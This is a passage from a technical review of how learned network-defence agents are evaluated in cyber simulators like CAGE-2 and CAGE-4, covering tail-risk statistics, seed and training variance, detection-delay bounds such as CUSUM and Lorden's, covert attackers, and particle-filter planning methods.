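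$$P(Y>y\mid Y>0)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how heavy the tail is. An analyst could fit these two numbers to the worst 500 of 10,000 episodes and read off the loss to expect once in 100,000. This assumes that the episodes are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that whatever makes the observed bad episodes bad also produces the disasters.

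The last assumption fits these simulators poorly. In CAGE-2, an episode's loss jumps by 10 points or more once Impact succeeds, so a curve fitted to episodes without Impact extrapolates the losses from cleaning up ordinary machines and contains no information about losing the server. The method is more useful when the data include many disruptions and the aim is to estimate how long the worst ones last. Even then, simulated losses are capped because every episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

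*Importance sampling* makes the disaster more common during testing, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a disaster requires three missed alerts in a row, each with probability 10%, so it happens once in 1,000 attempts. If the tester raises the chance of each miss to 50%, it happens once in 8. Each disaster then counts with a weight of $(0.1/0.5)^3=0.008$, and 0.008 / 8 recovers the original rate of 1 in 1,000. A run of 1,000 attempts now contains about 125 disasters instead of about one.

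The tester has to know which random events lead to disaster and be able to change their probabilities. If the changes make another route to disaster less likely, the test will usually miss that route and underestimate the risk.

*Splitting* divides the path to a severe outcome into stages. The tester might run 1,000 episodes, save the state of each one in which the attacker gets root on an enterprise server, and start 1,000 new runs from those states. The tester then saves the states in which the attacker gets root on the operational server, and starts another 1,000 runs from those to see how many reach Impact. If each stage succeeds 10% of the time, the overall probability is again one in 1,000, but the tester sees about 100 successes at each stage. In the ideal case the relative error is about 16%, compared with 58% for 3,000 plain episodes. The real error is larger because runs that start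 from the same saved state tend to resemble each other. The method also requires a simulator that can save and reload its state.

All three methods estimate the risk from the simulated attacker. They cannot correct for an attacker that behaves differently.

### Why event counts belong next to the returns

A return combines penalties for severe outcomes with routine penalties, and in CAGE-4 the routine penalties make up most of it. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) introduced H-MARL Expert, in which a hand-written master policy chooses among learned sub-policies, in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*. They note that the attacker scores about 60 points per episode in the undefended contractor network. Rice and colleagues found that H-MARL Expert also loses about 37 points per episode for its own Restore actions. That leaves only about 40 of the 136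 points lost for everything else that goes wrong in the seven defended zones.

Penalties for Restores can also account for much of the difference in return between defenders. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, KEEP scored 51 points below H-MARL Expert, and 40 of those points came from the penalty for additional Restores. The gap is therefore weak evidence that KEEP is worse at keeping attackers out, though it may well be.

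Counting severe outcomes directly avoids this problem. For each type of outcome, a report could give the share of episodes in which it happened, how many steps it lasted, and the number of episodes tested. Rice and colleagues point out that CAGE-4's evaluation script doesn't save the reward at each step or the true state of the network, so these figures are difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

Event counts also need clear definitions. Rice and colleagues calculated the share of KEEP's Restores that were justified under two definitions, using the same Restores in the same episodes. The share was 45.6% when a Restore counted as justified if the attacker was on the machine just before the restoration finished, and 71.6% when an alert about the machine since its last clean-up was enough.

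### Luck in the simulator and luck in the policy

Two test results can differ for four reasons: the environment may present an easier or harder network, the policy may make different random choices, two training runs of the same algorithm may produce different policies, and the attacker may differ.

Rice and colleagues separated the first two for KEEP. They fixed 100 random seeds for the environment and ran the same released policy on each of these scenarios four times, changing only the seed for the policy's own choices. Returns within one scenario had a standard deviation of 59.4 points, while the difficulty of the scenarios varied with a standard deviation of only 21.0. The policy's share of the variance was therefore

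$$\frac{59.4^2}{59.4^2+21.0^2}\approx 88.9\%$$

This share, 88.9% of the variation, includes everything that follows from a different choice. If the defender restores a different machine at step 50, the attacker and the users may act differently afterwards. The policy is not necessarily at fault for the whole share, because a sensible action can also have an unlucky outcome.

A few scenarios account for much of the result. The standard deviation between repeats was 36.5 points in the median scenario but 335 in the most variable one. Without the five most variable scenarios, the share drops to 72.0%. The 95% interval for the full set is 71.6% to 99.8%. Rare disasters that depend on how a particular episode unfolds would produce this pattern. Running each scenario once would miss many of these disasters.

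When Rice and colleagues removed the randomness from KEEP's choices by having it always take its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552, and the standard deviation between episodes rose from 61 to 344.

KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two sets of runs with the same policy on the same 100 scenarios differed by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries on the CAGE-4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, the gap is too small to show which entry is better.

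### Differences between training runs

Random variation between training runs can affect results more than all of this. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training code, trained it from scratch three times, and tested each policy with four sets of 100 episodes. The three policies averaged −317, −219 and −190, compared with −191 for the released policy. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect differences in learning speed.

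More training does not reliably solve the problem. Rice and colleagues continued training the released policy in three separate runs, against an attacker that returned to captured machines half as often as the most aggressive one in the audit. The score against that attacker rose by 70 points in one run but fell by 52 and 124 in the other two. Against the most aggressive attacker, the average score rose in all three runs, by 26 to 109 points.

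Someone who plans to train and deploy a defender therefore needs to know how often training fails, which they cannot learn from thousands of test episodes with one policy. For this estimate, $n$ in the zero-event formula is the number of training runs. After three runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that fail is still 63%.

*SoK* recommends at least 5 training runs, and preferably 20 or 50, along with confidence intervals and a tail measure such as CVaR. If none of the runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rate are 45% for 5 runs, 14% for 20 and 6% for 50. Of the 66 papers in the survey, 38 do not discuss multiple runs or variance.

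### What averaging can hide in a tail measure

Bates and colleagues report a tail measure they call *risk across fixed-policy rollouts*. For each of their 25 trained policies, they calculate the average ground-truth score per step in each of its 1,000 test episodes. The measure is the CVaR of these averages at 5%, which here is the mean of the highest 5% because a higher score is worse.

In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the best policies have a mean of 0.90 and a tail of 0.96. No policy can reduce this tail, for the same reason that none can reduce the mean. By chance, the attacker attacks on more than 90% of steps in some episodes, and in the 5% of episodes with the most attacks, it attacks on about 96% of steps on average.

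The measure looks much less informative where training sometimes fails. When Bates and colleagues rewarded policies only for a clean network, 23 of 25 achieved a perfect score of 0 on the 50-node network with the defender moving first and decoys available. The average across all 25 was 1.36, so the attacker must have held about 17 nodes on average under the other two. If the 5% tail were taken from all 25,000 episodes together, the measure would be at least 17, because these two policies account for 8% of the episodes.

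The published tail, averaged over five network sizes, is 0.28, compared with a mean of 0.27. The tail for the 50-node network can therefore be at most about 1.4, even if the other four sizes contribute nothing. Bates and colleagues must therefore have calculated the tail separately for each policy and then averaged over the 25 policies, although in one place they describe it as the worst 5% of policies. The result shows how much a typical policy's episodes vary, but not the risk of ending up with one of the two failed policies.

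Averaging over steps can also hide brief but severe compromises. An episode in which the attacker holds ten nodes for five steps and none for the other 95 scores 0.5 per step, which is better than the 0.9 for an episode in which the attacker holds one node for 90 steps. The score gives every machine equal weight, so the operational server counts the same as an office computer.

In MiniCAGE, this tail measure still reveals a weakness that the mean does not. Defenders trained with the simple reward had fewer compromised machines on average than those trained with the standard penalties, but their tail result was worse (3.11 against 2.02).

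The difference also appears in the standard CAGE-2 points, where the simple reward led to a better median (−0.97 against −1.09 per step) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99), as one would expect if most episodes went better and a few went much worse. Bates and colleagues attribute the heavier tail to disruption of the operational server, but their event counts explain only a little of it. An additional 0.25 Impacts per episode, at 10 points each, would lower the mean by 0.025 per step, while the actual difference is 0.38.

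### The attacker is not a random draw

The environment, the policy's choices and the training run all vary at random, so it makes sense to average over them or give a percentile. But a real attacker chooses its strategy, and no one knows the probability of meeting a particular one, so reporting the results for each attacker separately is more informative.

The impact-focused attacker in the audit by Rice and colleagues raised the losses of both reference defenders about sixfold. Besides being faster and more damaging than the standard attacker, it returns more often to machines it already controls. The audit varied this last difference separately for KEEP:

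| Attacker | KEEP's average return |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| Faster and more damaging, picks machines at random | −317 |
| Same, with 4% priority for machines it already controls | −325 |
| Same, with 16% | −539 |
| Same, with 32% | −773 |
| Same, with 48% | −928 |
| Same, with 64% | −1,116 |

Most of the increase comes from the attacker returning to machines it has already captured, a simple change that requires no new hacking technique. The standard deviation between episodes also rose, from 61 for the standard attacker to 273 for the last attacker in the table. A one-in-1,000 loss against the standard attacker could be ordinary against this one.

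By contrast, seven of eight attackers from *Trident*, a 2026 framework for testing learned defenders, did less damage against KEEP than the standard attacker did. KEEP averaged between −99 and −206 against the eight. A test against several attackers is therefore not necessarily difficult.

### What the published CAGE-4 scores can show

Published CAGE-4 scores mostly consist of a mean and a "±", which does not always stand for the same thing. The figures below come from Rice and colleagues' audit and Silva's literature review. All are for the standard attacker except those from the language-model test, which used five attackers.

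| Defender | How it decides | Mean | ± | What the ± describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the challenge (2024) | hand-written rules | −113 | 35 | unlabelled, 100 episodes |
| H-MARL Expert | rules plus learned sub-policies | −130 | 45 | spread between 100 episodes |
| H-MARL Expert, tested for Trident (2026) | same | −133 | 0.87 | spread between three averages of 500 episodes |
| ACDZero (2026) | learned, with tree search | −150 | 20 | spread over 100 episodes |
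| KEEP | learned | −194 | 84 | unlabelled, 100 episodes |
| KEEP, retrained for Trident (2026) | learned | −202 | 1.4 | spread between three averages of 500 episodes |
| GPT o1-mini (2025) | language model | about −2,888 | none | two episodes |
| No defence | does nothing | −6,593 | 1,340 | spread between 100 episodes |

Averaging 500 episodes shrinks random variation by a factor of about 22 and hides individual disasters, so the ± of 0.87 does not mean that H-MARL Expert became fifty times more consistent. The figure for ACDZero is also hard to interpret, because the same paper gives KEEP a standard deviation of 21, while Rice and colleagues measured between 49 and 83 in four tests.

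HC-MARL, another system from 2026, has reported averages of −132 and −146, but it uses seven defenders instead of the benchmark's five. The language-model result is based on very little data and a model released in 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models would do.

Hand-written rules have the best mean and a smaller spread than KEEP. The four entries that ranked above KEEP in the challenge have no released code or trained policies, so other researchers cannot run them for thousands of episodes to measure their rare severe outcomes.

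The mean and standard deviation of returns limit how often very low returns can occur. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a return lies at least $k$ standard deviations below the mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the published figures are accurate and the unlabelled ones are standard deviations between episodes, a return of −300 or worse happens in at most 3.4% of episodes for the best challenge entry, 6.4% for H-MARL Expert and 38% for KEEP. The true rates could be far lower, but the published summaries do not contain enough information to narrow them down.

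## Why can a defender not always tell that an attack is under way?

A severe loss often begins when the defender sees some sign of the attack and does nothing. Sometimes a defender with a better policy would have acted, but in other cases doing nothing was the right decision on the evidence, because nearly all similar alerts come from clean machines.

### Most alerts are false when attacks are rare

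Suppose 0.1% of the machines in a large network are compromised, and a sensor raises an alert on 90% of compromised machines and 1% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 machines, 10 are compromised and 9,990 are clean. The sensor raises an alert on 9 of the compromised machines and about 100 of the clean ones, so a machine with an alert has a 9 in 109, or about 8%, chance of being compromised.

The same calculation in terms of odds shows which number matters most:

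$$\frac{P(\text{compromised}\mid\text{alert})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alert})}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}\approx 0.09$$

The second fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the signal appears on a compromised machine than on a clean one. Here it is 90, but the odds of compromise started at about 1 to 1,000, so the signal raises the probability to only 8%. A perfect hit rate would raise it to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

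Simulators mostly hide this problem because almost every episode includes an attacker. Unless someone corrects for this, a defender trained where attacks are common will overestimate how reliable alerts are on a real network.

### When is a costly response worth making?

Let $C$ be the cost of restoring a machine and $H$ the loss that restoring it would prevent if it really is compromised. With a belief $b$ that it is compromised, restoring now beats never restoring if

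$$b\,H\ge C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b\ge \frac{C}{H}$$

In CAGE-2 a restoration costs 1 point. With 50 steps left, a compromised user machine would lose 5 points if nobody cleaned it, so the threshold is 20%. For an enterprise server the loss is 50 points and the threshold 2%. At a belief of 8%, the defender should restore the server and leave the user machine alone. (This counts only each machine's own penalty. A user machine that gives the attacker a route to the servers deserves a lower threshold.)

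The defender can also wait for more evidence, which raises the threshold for restoring a machine. If the next step were certain to reveal whether an attack was under way, waiting would risk one more step of damage but might avoid an unnecessary restoration. Restoring the user machine immediately would then make sense only above 91%. The true threshold is between 20% and 91%, depending on how informative the next signals are likely to be.

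With a threshold of 20% and a single reading per machine, the best policy restores none of the 10,000 machines, so all ten real compromises stay in place. The defender's belief that a machine is compromised is 8% for nine of them and 0.01% for the one that raised no alert. With a second, independent reading, about eight of the ten compromised machines have two alerts and a belief of 89%, so the defender restores them along with one clean machine. The other two have at most one alert and a belief below 1%, so the best policy still leaves them alone.

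### A limit on every detection rule

However complicated a detection rule is, it divides the possible signals into those that set off an alarm and those that do not. Let $A$ be the set that does, $P_0$ the distribution of signals without an attack and $P_1$ the distribution during one. The false-alarm probability is $P_0(A)$ and the miss probability is $1-P_1(A)$, so

$$P(\text{miss})+P(\text{false alarm})=1-\big[P_1(A)-P_0(A)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

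where the *total variation distance* is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\frac12\sum_x\big|P_1(x)-P_0(x)\big|$$

This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of signals. If it is 0, the signals carry no information about whether an attack is under way, and if it is 1, some rule can tell without error. The rule that reaches the limit raises an alarm whenever the signal is more probable under attack than without one. Adding randomness to a rule cannot beat the limit, because a random rule is a mixture of fixed rules that each obey it.

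The sensor on the made-up host from earlier raises an alert on 60% of compromised machines and 5% of clean ones. The distance between the two alert distributions is 0.55, so the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed compromise add up to at least 0.45. A defender that needs a false-alarm rate of 1% has to ignore four alerts in five, so it misses 88% of compromises.

Memory helps because it lets the defender combine several readings. With two independent readings, the smallest possible sum of errors falls from 0.45 to 0.26, with three to 0.21 and with five to 0.11. But the limit still applies, because the whole record of readings can be treated as one long signal. *Mobility-Assisted Covert Communication over Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2020) applies the limit this way to an eavesdropper who may test any window of received signals. A larger neural network cannot get past the limit, because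 it only computes a different function of the same record, and no function of the record can separate the two cases better than the record itself. Training can bring a defender's errors down to the limit, but reducing them further takes more or better readings, and the attack continues while the defender collects more.

### How long does it take to be sure?

Statisticians study this race as *quickest change detection*. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the results. Signals follow a distribution $f_0$ until some unknown moment and $f_1$ afterwards, and the detector has to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many before it. Two quantities determine how fast it can be. One is $\gamma$, the mean number of steps between false alarms. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

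$$D(f_1\Vert f_0)=\sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

which is the average evidence for an attack that each step supplies while the attack is going on. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that as $\gamma$ grows, every detector has a worst-case average delay of at least about

$$\text{delay}\gtrsim\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\Vert f_0)}$$

"Worst-case" here means the least favourable starting time and the least favourable sequence of signals before it. Xie and colleagues report that the same expression also limits a less pessimistic measure, which averages over the earlier signals.

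The rule that achieves this is simple. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

$$W_t=\max\!\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right)$$

CUSUM raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold of roughly $\ln\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the average number of steps between false alarms. For the 60%/5% sensor, each alert adds 2.48 to the score and each quiet step subtracts 0.87. If false alarms are 10,000 steps apart on average, the threshold is about 9.2, so four alerts in a row trigger the alarm. Apart from a small detail in how the score restarts, CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, so a neural network trained on the same signals can at best match it.

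A quieter attack might supply only 0.1 nats per step, for example by raising a normally distributed alert count by 0.45 standard deviations. With 10,000 steps between false alarms, the formula gives 9.21 / 0.1, or about 92 steps.

That figure is the leading term for very rare false alarms, and for weak signals it is too high. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse a sharper approximation. For normal signals with equal spread, one first finds the threshold $h$ that gives the desired $\gamma$, and then the delay:

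$$\gamma\approx\frac{e^{h}-h-1}{D},\qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{e^{-h}+h-1}{D}$$

| Steps between false alarms | Real time at 30 seconds a step | Delay, leading term | Delay, sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 46 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 69 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 92 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 5 weeks | 115 | 82 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold delays detection by only about 20 steps, but many defenders cannot wait that long. The three scripted attackers in Hammar and Stadler's tests need 14 to 19 steps of 30 seconds to work through their targets. With a signal of 0.1 nats per step, a defender can detect them in time only if it accepts a false alarm about every 50 minutes. If it responds by blocking the gateway, false alarms that frequent would disrupt the service unacceptably.

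Although the average delay is 59 steps, the defender sometimes detects a 14-step attack in time by chance. Suppose it knew exactly which 14 steps the attack would occupy if there was one. The best test for a given false-alarm rate would compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). If the defender may raise a false alarm in 1% of 14-step windows without an attack, it misses 74% of attacks. At 0.14%, or one false alarm per 10,000 steps, it misses 91%.

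*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a version for episodes of fixed length. Suppose a 500-step episode has the same weak signal, and the defender must keep the chance of any false alarm to 5% and catch 90% of attacks by a deadline. By the paper's formula, that deadline can be no earlier than about 45 steps. This formula is also an approximation that becomes exact only for long episodes.

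### What the delay bound assumes

Lorden's result assumes that signals are independent from step to step, that they have the same distribution throughout the attack, and that the defender knows their distributions both before and during the attack. A computer network does not fully meet any of these assumptions.

Alerts are not independent when one cause produces many of them. If a faulty backup job sets off the same rule every few minutes, the tenth alert adds almost no evidence to the first, and a CUSUM score that treats them as independent will raise false alarms. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) shows that a modified bound still holds if the average evidence per step converges to a constant, which then replaces $D$. A short attack that moves from scanning to exploitation to escalation may be over before the average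 converges.

A defender that does not know the attack distribution cannot do better than one that does, so the bound on detection delay still holds, but perhaps no defender can reach it. For a new kind of attack, the real delay may be much longer.

Knowing how often attacks begin lets a defender detect them slightly sooner. In the version of the problem treated in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), this knowledge adds to the evidence from each step. Suppose attacks start with probability 0.01 per step, and at most 1% of alarms may come before an attack starts. With a signal of 0.1 nats per step, the defender detects an attack about 42 steps after it begins, compared with 46 without using the rate.

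### Intrusion response as optimal stopping

Hammar and Stadler's gateway model applies this theory to a defender that acts. The model has two hidden states, intrusion and no intrusion. At each step, the defender sees the number of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. It then either continues or "stops", which means taking the next defensive measure on a fixed list. The first measure revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, and the last shuts the gateway.

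The case with a single measure, in Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, makes the threshold easy to calculate. Stopping earns 100 points during an intrusion and loses 100 before one. Continuing earns 10 for keeping the service up and loses 100 if an intrusion is going on. Looking only one step ahead, stopping is better when

$$100b-100(1-b)\ \ge\ 10-100b\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\ge\frac{110}{300}\approx 0.37$$

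The full solution also includes the value of later steps, which changes the value of the threshold but leaves the rule in the same form. With several measures, the best policy has one threshold for each, provided that higher counts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Each threshold is at least as high as the one before it on the list, so shutting the gateway requires at least as much certainty as revoking certificates.

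Hammar and Stadler measured alert counts in an emulated network with 31 components, simulated clients and a real intrusion detection system, over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds each. They scripted three attackers. The novice guesses passwords by brute force and scans ports noisily, and its alert counts clearly stand out. The experienced attacker and the expert scan more quietly, and the expert avoids brute force altogether. Both attackers' counts mostly overlap with those of ordinary traffic, which is the situation the two-hypothesis bound describes.

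Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy against each attacker for 10,000 simulated episodes, repeated this with five random seeds, and tested the policies in 500 simulated and 5 emulated episodes. They compared these policies with a defender that stops at any alert, one that follows the detection system's recommendations, and an ideal defender that knows when the intrusion starts. The learned policies clearly beat the first two and came close to the ideal one. The policies did best against the novice, and more often acted before any intrusion had begun when facing the other two attackers.

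The remaining gap to the ideal defender combines the unavoidable loss from hidden information with any loss from flaws in the learned policy. The experiment cannot separate the two, but both must be small in this model because the whole gap is small. This is encouraging, though it seems at first to contradict the long delays in the table above.

The task setup is part of the explanation. Each policy faced the attacker it had trained against and calculated its belief from alert distributions measured for that attacker, so the assumption that these distributions are known was guaranteed to hold. Intrusions also began with probability 0.01 per step, or about once every 50 minutes. On a network with one intrusion a year, the rate would be about 10,000 times lower, and the defender would need roughly nine more nats of evidence to reach the same belief. Gathering that evidence at 0.1 nats per step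 would take more than 90 extra steps.

The reported prevention rate of close to 100% should also be read with care, because a defender that acts very late still counts as preventing the intrusion. In the simulation, an attacker that finishes its list of targets starts again, and the episode runs until the defender takes its last measure. The reward and the time to the last measure are better indicators of the damage. Hammar (2024) notes in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that earlier response systems with proofs of optimality had been limited to theory and simulation. Even five emulated episodes were therefore a step forward, though far too few to reveal a rare failure.

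In the single-measure experiment, which used the same kind of data, a defender that shut the gateway at the first alert did so too early in 80% of episodes. The learned policy waited until the running total of alerts passed about 130.

### Attackers who lower their signal

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models an attacker that, unlike the attacker considered so far, takes the detector into account. It knows all the defender's alerts and past actions, and it chooses when to start the intrusion and when to break it off. Both sides learned by playing against each other. The attacker's best strategy also has thresholds, and the attacker holds back or withdraws when the defender is likely to act.

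The attacker could do the most harm when the defender put the probability of an intrusion at about 25%. Hammar and Stadler suggest that this leaves the defender uncertain without prompting it to use up its defensive measures before the attack. Against the adapting attacker, intrusions lasted 2 steps on average with the learned defender and 3 with a defender that followed the detection system's recommendations. A defender that reacted to every alert cut the average to nearly 0, but only because it usually took all its measures before an intrusion began, and it blocked nearly all traffic, including traffic from clients. The attacker controlled only its timing; its commands were picked at random from a fixed list, so it could not favour those that set off fewer alerts.

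An attacker has a much stronger option if it can choose actions that are less likely to trigger an alert. In CAGE-4, for example, a slow scan has a 25% chance of triggering an alert and a fast scan has a 75% chance. If a clean period of the same length has a 1% chance of producing a false alert, the slow scan gives the defender an average of 0.6 nats of evidence that an attack is under way, compared with 2.9 nats for the fast scan.

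Ramtin and colleagues analyse an attacker that knows the defender's false-alarm limit and weakens its signal as that limit gets stricter. If the signal per step shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma$, the detection delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$ rather than to its logarithm. With 10,000 steps between false alarms and a signal of 0.0001 nats per step, their formula gives a delay of about 4,600 steps, compared with 59 at 0.1 nats. The defender then raises an alarm about every 4,600 steps during an attack and every 10,000 steps without one, so an alarm does little to show whether an attack is under way.

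Keeping records for longer does not rescue the defender. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Experimental Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio* (2025) uses to decide how faintly a hidden transmitter must send,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\le\sqrt{D/2}$$

where $D$ is the total evidence in the record. A thousand steps at 0.0001 nats add up to 0.1 nats, so the distance is at most 0.22. Any rule applied to the full thousand steps has a miss probability and a false-alarm probability that add up to at least 0.78.

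A quiet attacker does less damage per step, but whether it does less in total depends on how damage grows with the signal. If damage per step is proportional to the shift in the alert count, the quiet attacker does about a thirtieth of the damage per step but stays so long that the total is 2.5 times as large. Stealing data a little at a time might work like this. Taking over a server is different because it requires particular exploits, each of which leaves some minimum trace even if the attacker spreads them out. Simulated episodes of 100 or 500 steps leave little time for a slow attack, so benchmark results probably understate this threat.

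### Buying better information

A defender can also investigate instead of only listening. *FAST* (2026) derives the delay bound for a detector that chooses what to observe at each step. The bound has the same form as before, except that $D$ is now the most evidence that any available observation could supply, so one well-chosen check can provide more evidence than a long wait.

Users in CAGE-4 never touch decoys, so a single contact proves that an attack is under way, whatever the base rate. The divergence is then infinite and the logarithmic bound no longer applies. The delay depends only on how soon the attacker touches the decoy. If it does so with probability 0.2 at each step, the average wait is 5 steps, and a 14-step attack goes undetected about 4% of the time. On a real network, an administrator's inventory scan might also touch the decoy. With one such contact per 10,000 steps, each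 step of the attack still supplies about 1.3 nats of evidence, thirteen times as much as the weak signal above.

The defender can use the same reasoning as for the restoration threshold to decide whether a check is worth its penalty. Suppose the defender believes there is an 8% chance that the user machine is compromised, and that it loses 1 point for a restoration and 5 for an unnoticed compromise. Leaving the machine alone has an expected loss of 0.41 points. A check that always reveals the truth would cut this to 0.08, because the defender would restore the machine only in the 8% of cases that need it. The check is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.33 points.

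In CAGE-2, Analyse, the most thorough inspection, carries no penalty, but the defender can take only one action per step. Inspecting all thirteen machines in turn leaves each one uninspected for twelve of every thirteen steps. By checking a suspicious machine first, the defender can also lose its chance to use Remove, which also carries no penalty. Decoys take up steps too, and an attacker that learns to recognise them can avoid them.

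## How much of the loss would better inference or full sight remove?

A defender loses points partly because its sensors miss things and partly because it makes poor use of what they report. Researchers can roughly separate these causes in a simulator. Two methods for CAGE-2 keep the sensors as they are and improve the defender's estimate of the network's state and its planning. One experiment in CAGE-4 reveals the true state to the defender and measures how far the loss falls.

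### Estimating the hidden state with particles

CAGE-2 has about $10^{39}$ states, too many to calculate an exact belief over, so both methods approximate the belief with a *particle filter*. The filter keeps a large set of particles, each a complete guess at the state of the network, including which machines the attacker holds and with what level of access. If a machine is compromised in 8% of the particles, the defender assigns an 8% probability to it being compromised.

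The made-up host from earlier shows how an update works. Suppose the host is compromised in 50 of 1,000 particles. The filter first moves every particle forward by one simulated step, in which the attacker takes over the host in about 95 of the 950 particles where it was clean, so it is now compromised in 145. Then an alert arrives. The filter gives each particle a weight of 0.6 if the host is compromised and 0.05 if it is clean, the probabilities of an alert in the two cases. It then draws 1,000 new particles at random in proportion to these weights. The host is compromised in about 670 of them, which matches the 67% from the exact calculation.

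Hammar and colleagues weight their particles in this way. Le and Stadler instead pick a particle at random, simulate one step including the sensor readings, and keep the result only if the simulated readings match the real ones. In the example, 13% of attempts match, so producing 1,000 new particles takes about 7,700 simulated steps. In CAGE-2 the readings must match on every machine, so an unusual combination of readings can take much longer to match.

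Both versions approach the exact belief as the number of particles grows, but a limited set can lose rare possibilities. If the attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of holding the operational server, a set of 1,000 particles has a 37% chance of containing no such case. The defender then plans as if the server were certainly safe, and later evidence cannot restore the possibility unless the simulated attack happens to reach the server again. Losing these rare cases hardly affects the average score, but it could matter a great deal for severe outcomes.

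### Planning with the belief

Hammar and colleagues' method, C-POMCP (causal partially observable Monte Carlo planning), needs no training in advance. At each step of the episode it spends a few seconds building a tree of possible futures, whose branches are the defender's actions and the observations that might follow. It repeats this cycle until time runs out:

1. Draw a particle and treat it as the true state.
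2. Move down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest priority.
3. At the edge of the tree, add branches for the actions available there.
4. Play on for a number of steps with a simple base strategy, then add an estimate of the return for the rest of the episode.
5. Use the total to update the average return of every branch on the path.

The priority of an action in step 2 is

$$\hat J+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

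where $\hat J$ is the action's average return so far, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is how often the search has reached that point. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. Suppose that after 100 simulations Restore has averaged −14 in 80 trials and Analyse −14.5 in 20. With $c=3$, their priorities are −13.3 and −13.1, so the search tries Analyse next even though its average is worse. When the time is up, the defender takes the action with the best average.

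With 145 actions, the search tree grows too fast to explore well. C-POMCP therefore uses a graph of causes and effects in the network to discard actions that should not help. In CAGE-2, it never starts a decoy that is already running, cleans a machine it estimates to be clean, or analyses or places decoys on a machine it estimates to be compromised. This shrinks the tree by 90 to 95%.

Le and Stadler's method, BF-PPO (belief filter PPO), plans in advance by training a neural network. The network cannot take in a probability for each of $10^{39}$ states, so at every step the method draws one particle and gives the network that state as if it were true. If the estimated probability that a machine is compromised is 67%, the network receives a state in which it is compromised about two times out of three. Over many steps the network's actions reflect the uncertainty, but in any single step it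 cannot distinguish 67% from 100%. Unlike an optimal policy, it therefore cannot respond to uncertainty about a machine by analysing it.

### How close do the scores come to each other?

CARDIFF, the best entry on the CAGE-2 leaderboard, combines PPO with a hierarchy of policies and does not maintain an explicit belief state. The table gives average returns by episode length. Both tree searches had 15 seconds per decision and differ only in whether they use pruning.

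| Method | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF | −3.4 | −6.4 | −13.8 | −5.6 | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| C-POMCP | −3.4 | −6.6 | −13.0 | −5.7 | −8.6 | −15.9 |
| C-POMCP without pruning | −5.2 | −11.3 | −30.9 | −7.3 | −17.7 | −45.2 |
| BF-PPO | −3.4 | −6.2 | −12.8 | −4.2 | −6.9 | −11.6 |

The two tree searches receive the same observations and use the same kind of filter, so planning accounts for the 18-point gap between them over 100 steps against B-line and the 29-point gap against Meander. C-POMCP also does better with more time to plan, losing 25 points against B-line with a twentieth of a second per decision and 13 with five seconds. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) reports an even larger loss, averaging 61.7 points, for a policy that acts on particle-filter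 beliefs but does not search ahead. In all these results, accurate beliefs evidently help little without good planning.

Against B-line, the three leading methods finish within one point of each other, and one point is the penalty for a single Restore. Against Meander, CARDIFF loses 16.6 points and BF-PPO loses 5 fewer with the same sensors and actions. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from BF-PPO's belief, because the two methods also differ in structure and training. When Le and Stadler retrained CARDIFF for comparison, it was still improving after 400 rounds of updates, while BF-PPO had levelled off.

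### Is −13 the floor?

The B-line results do look like a floor on the loss. A policy trained without a belief, a policy trained with one and a tree search all score near −13, and C-POMCP does not improve with more than about five seconds of search.

But C-POMCP also levels off against Meander, scoring −16.3 with one second per decision and −16.1 with 30 seconds. BF-PPO scores over 4 points better there, so unless the two papers ran the simulator differently, C-POMCP levelled off below the best achievable score. The same could be true against B-line, although nobody has yet found a better method there.

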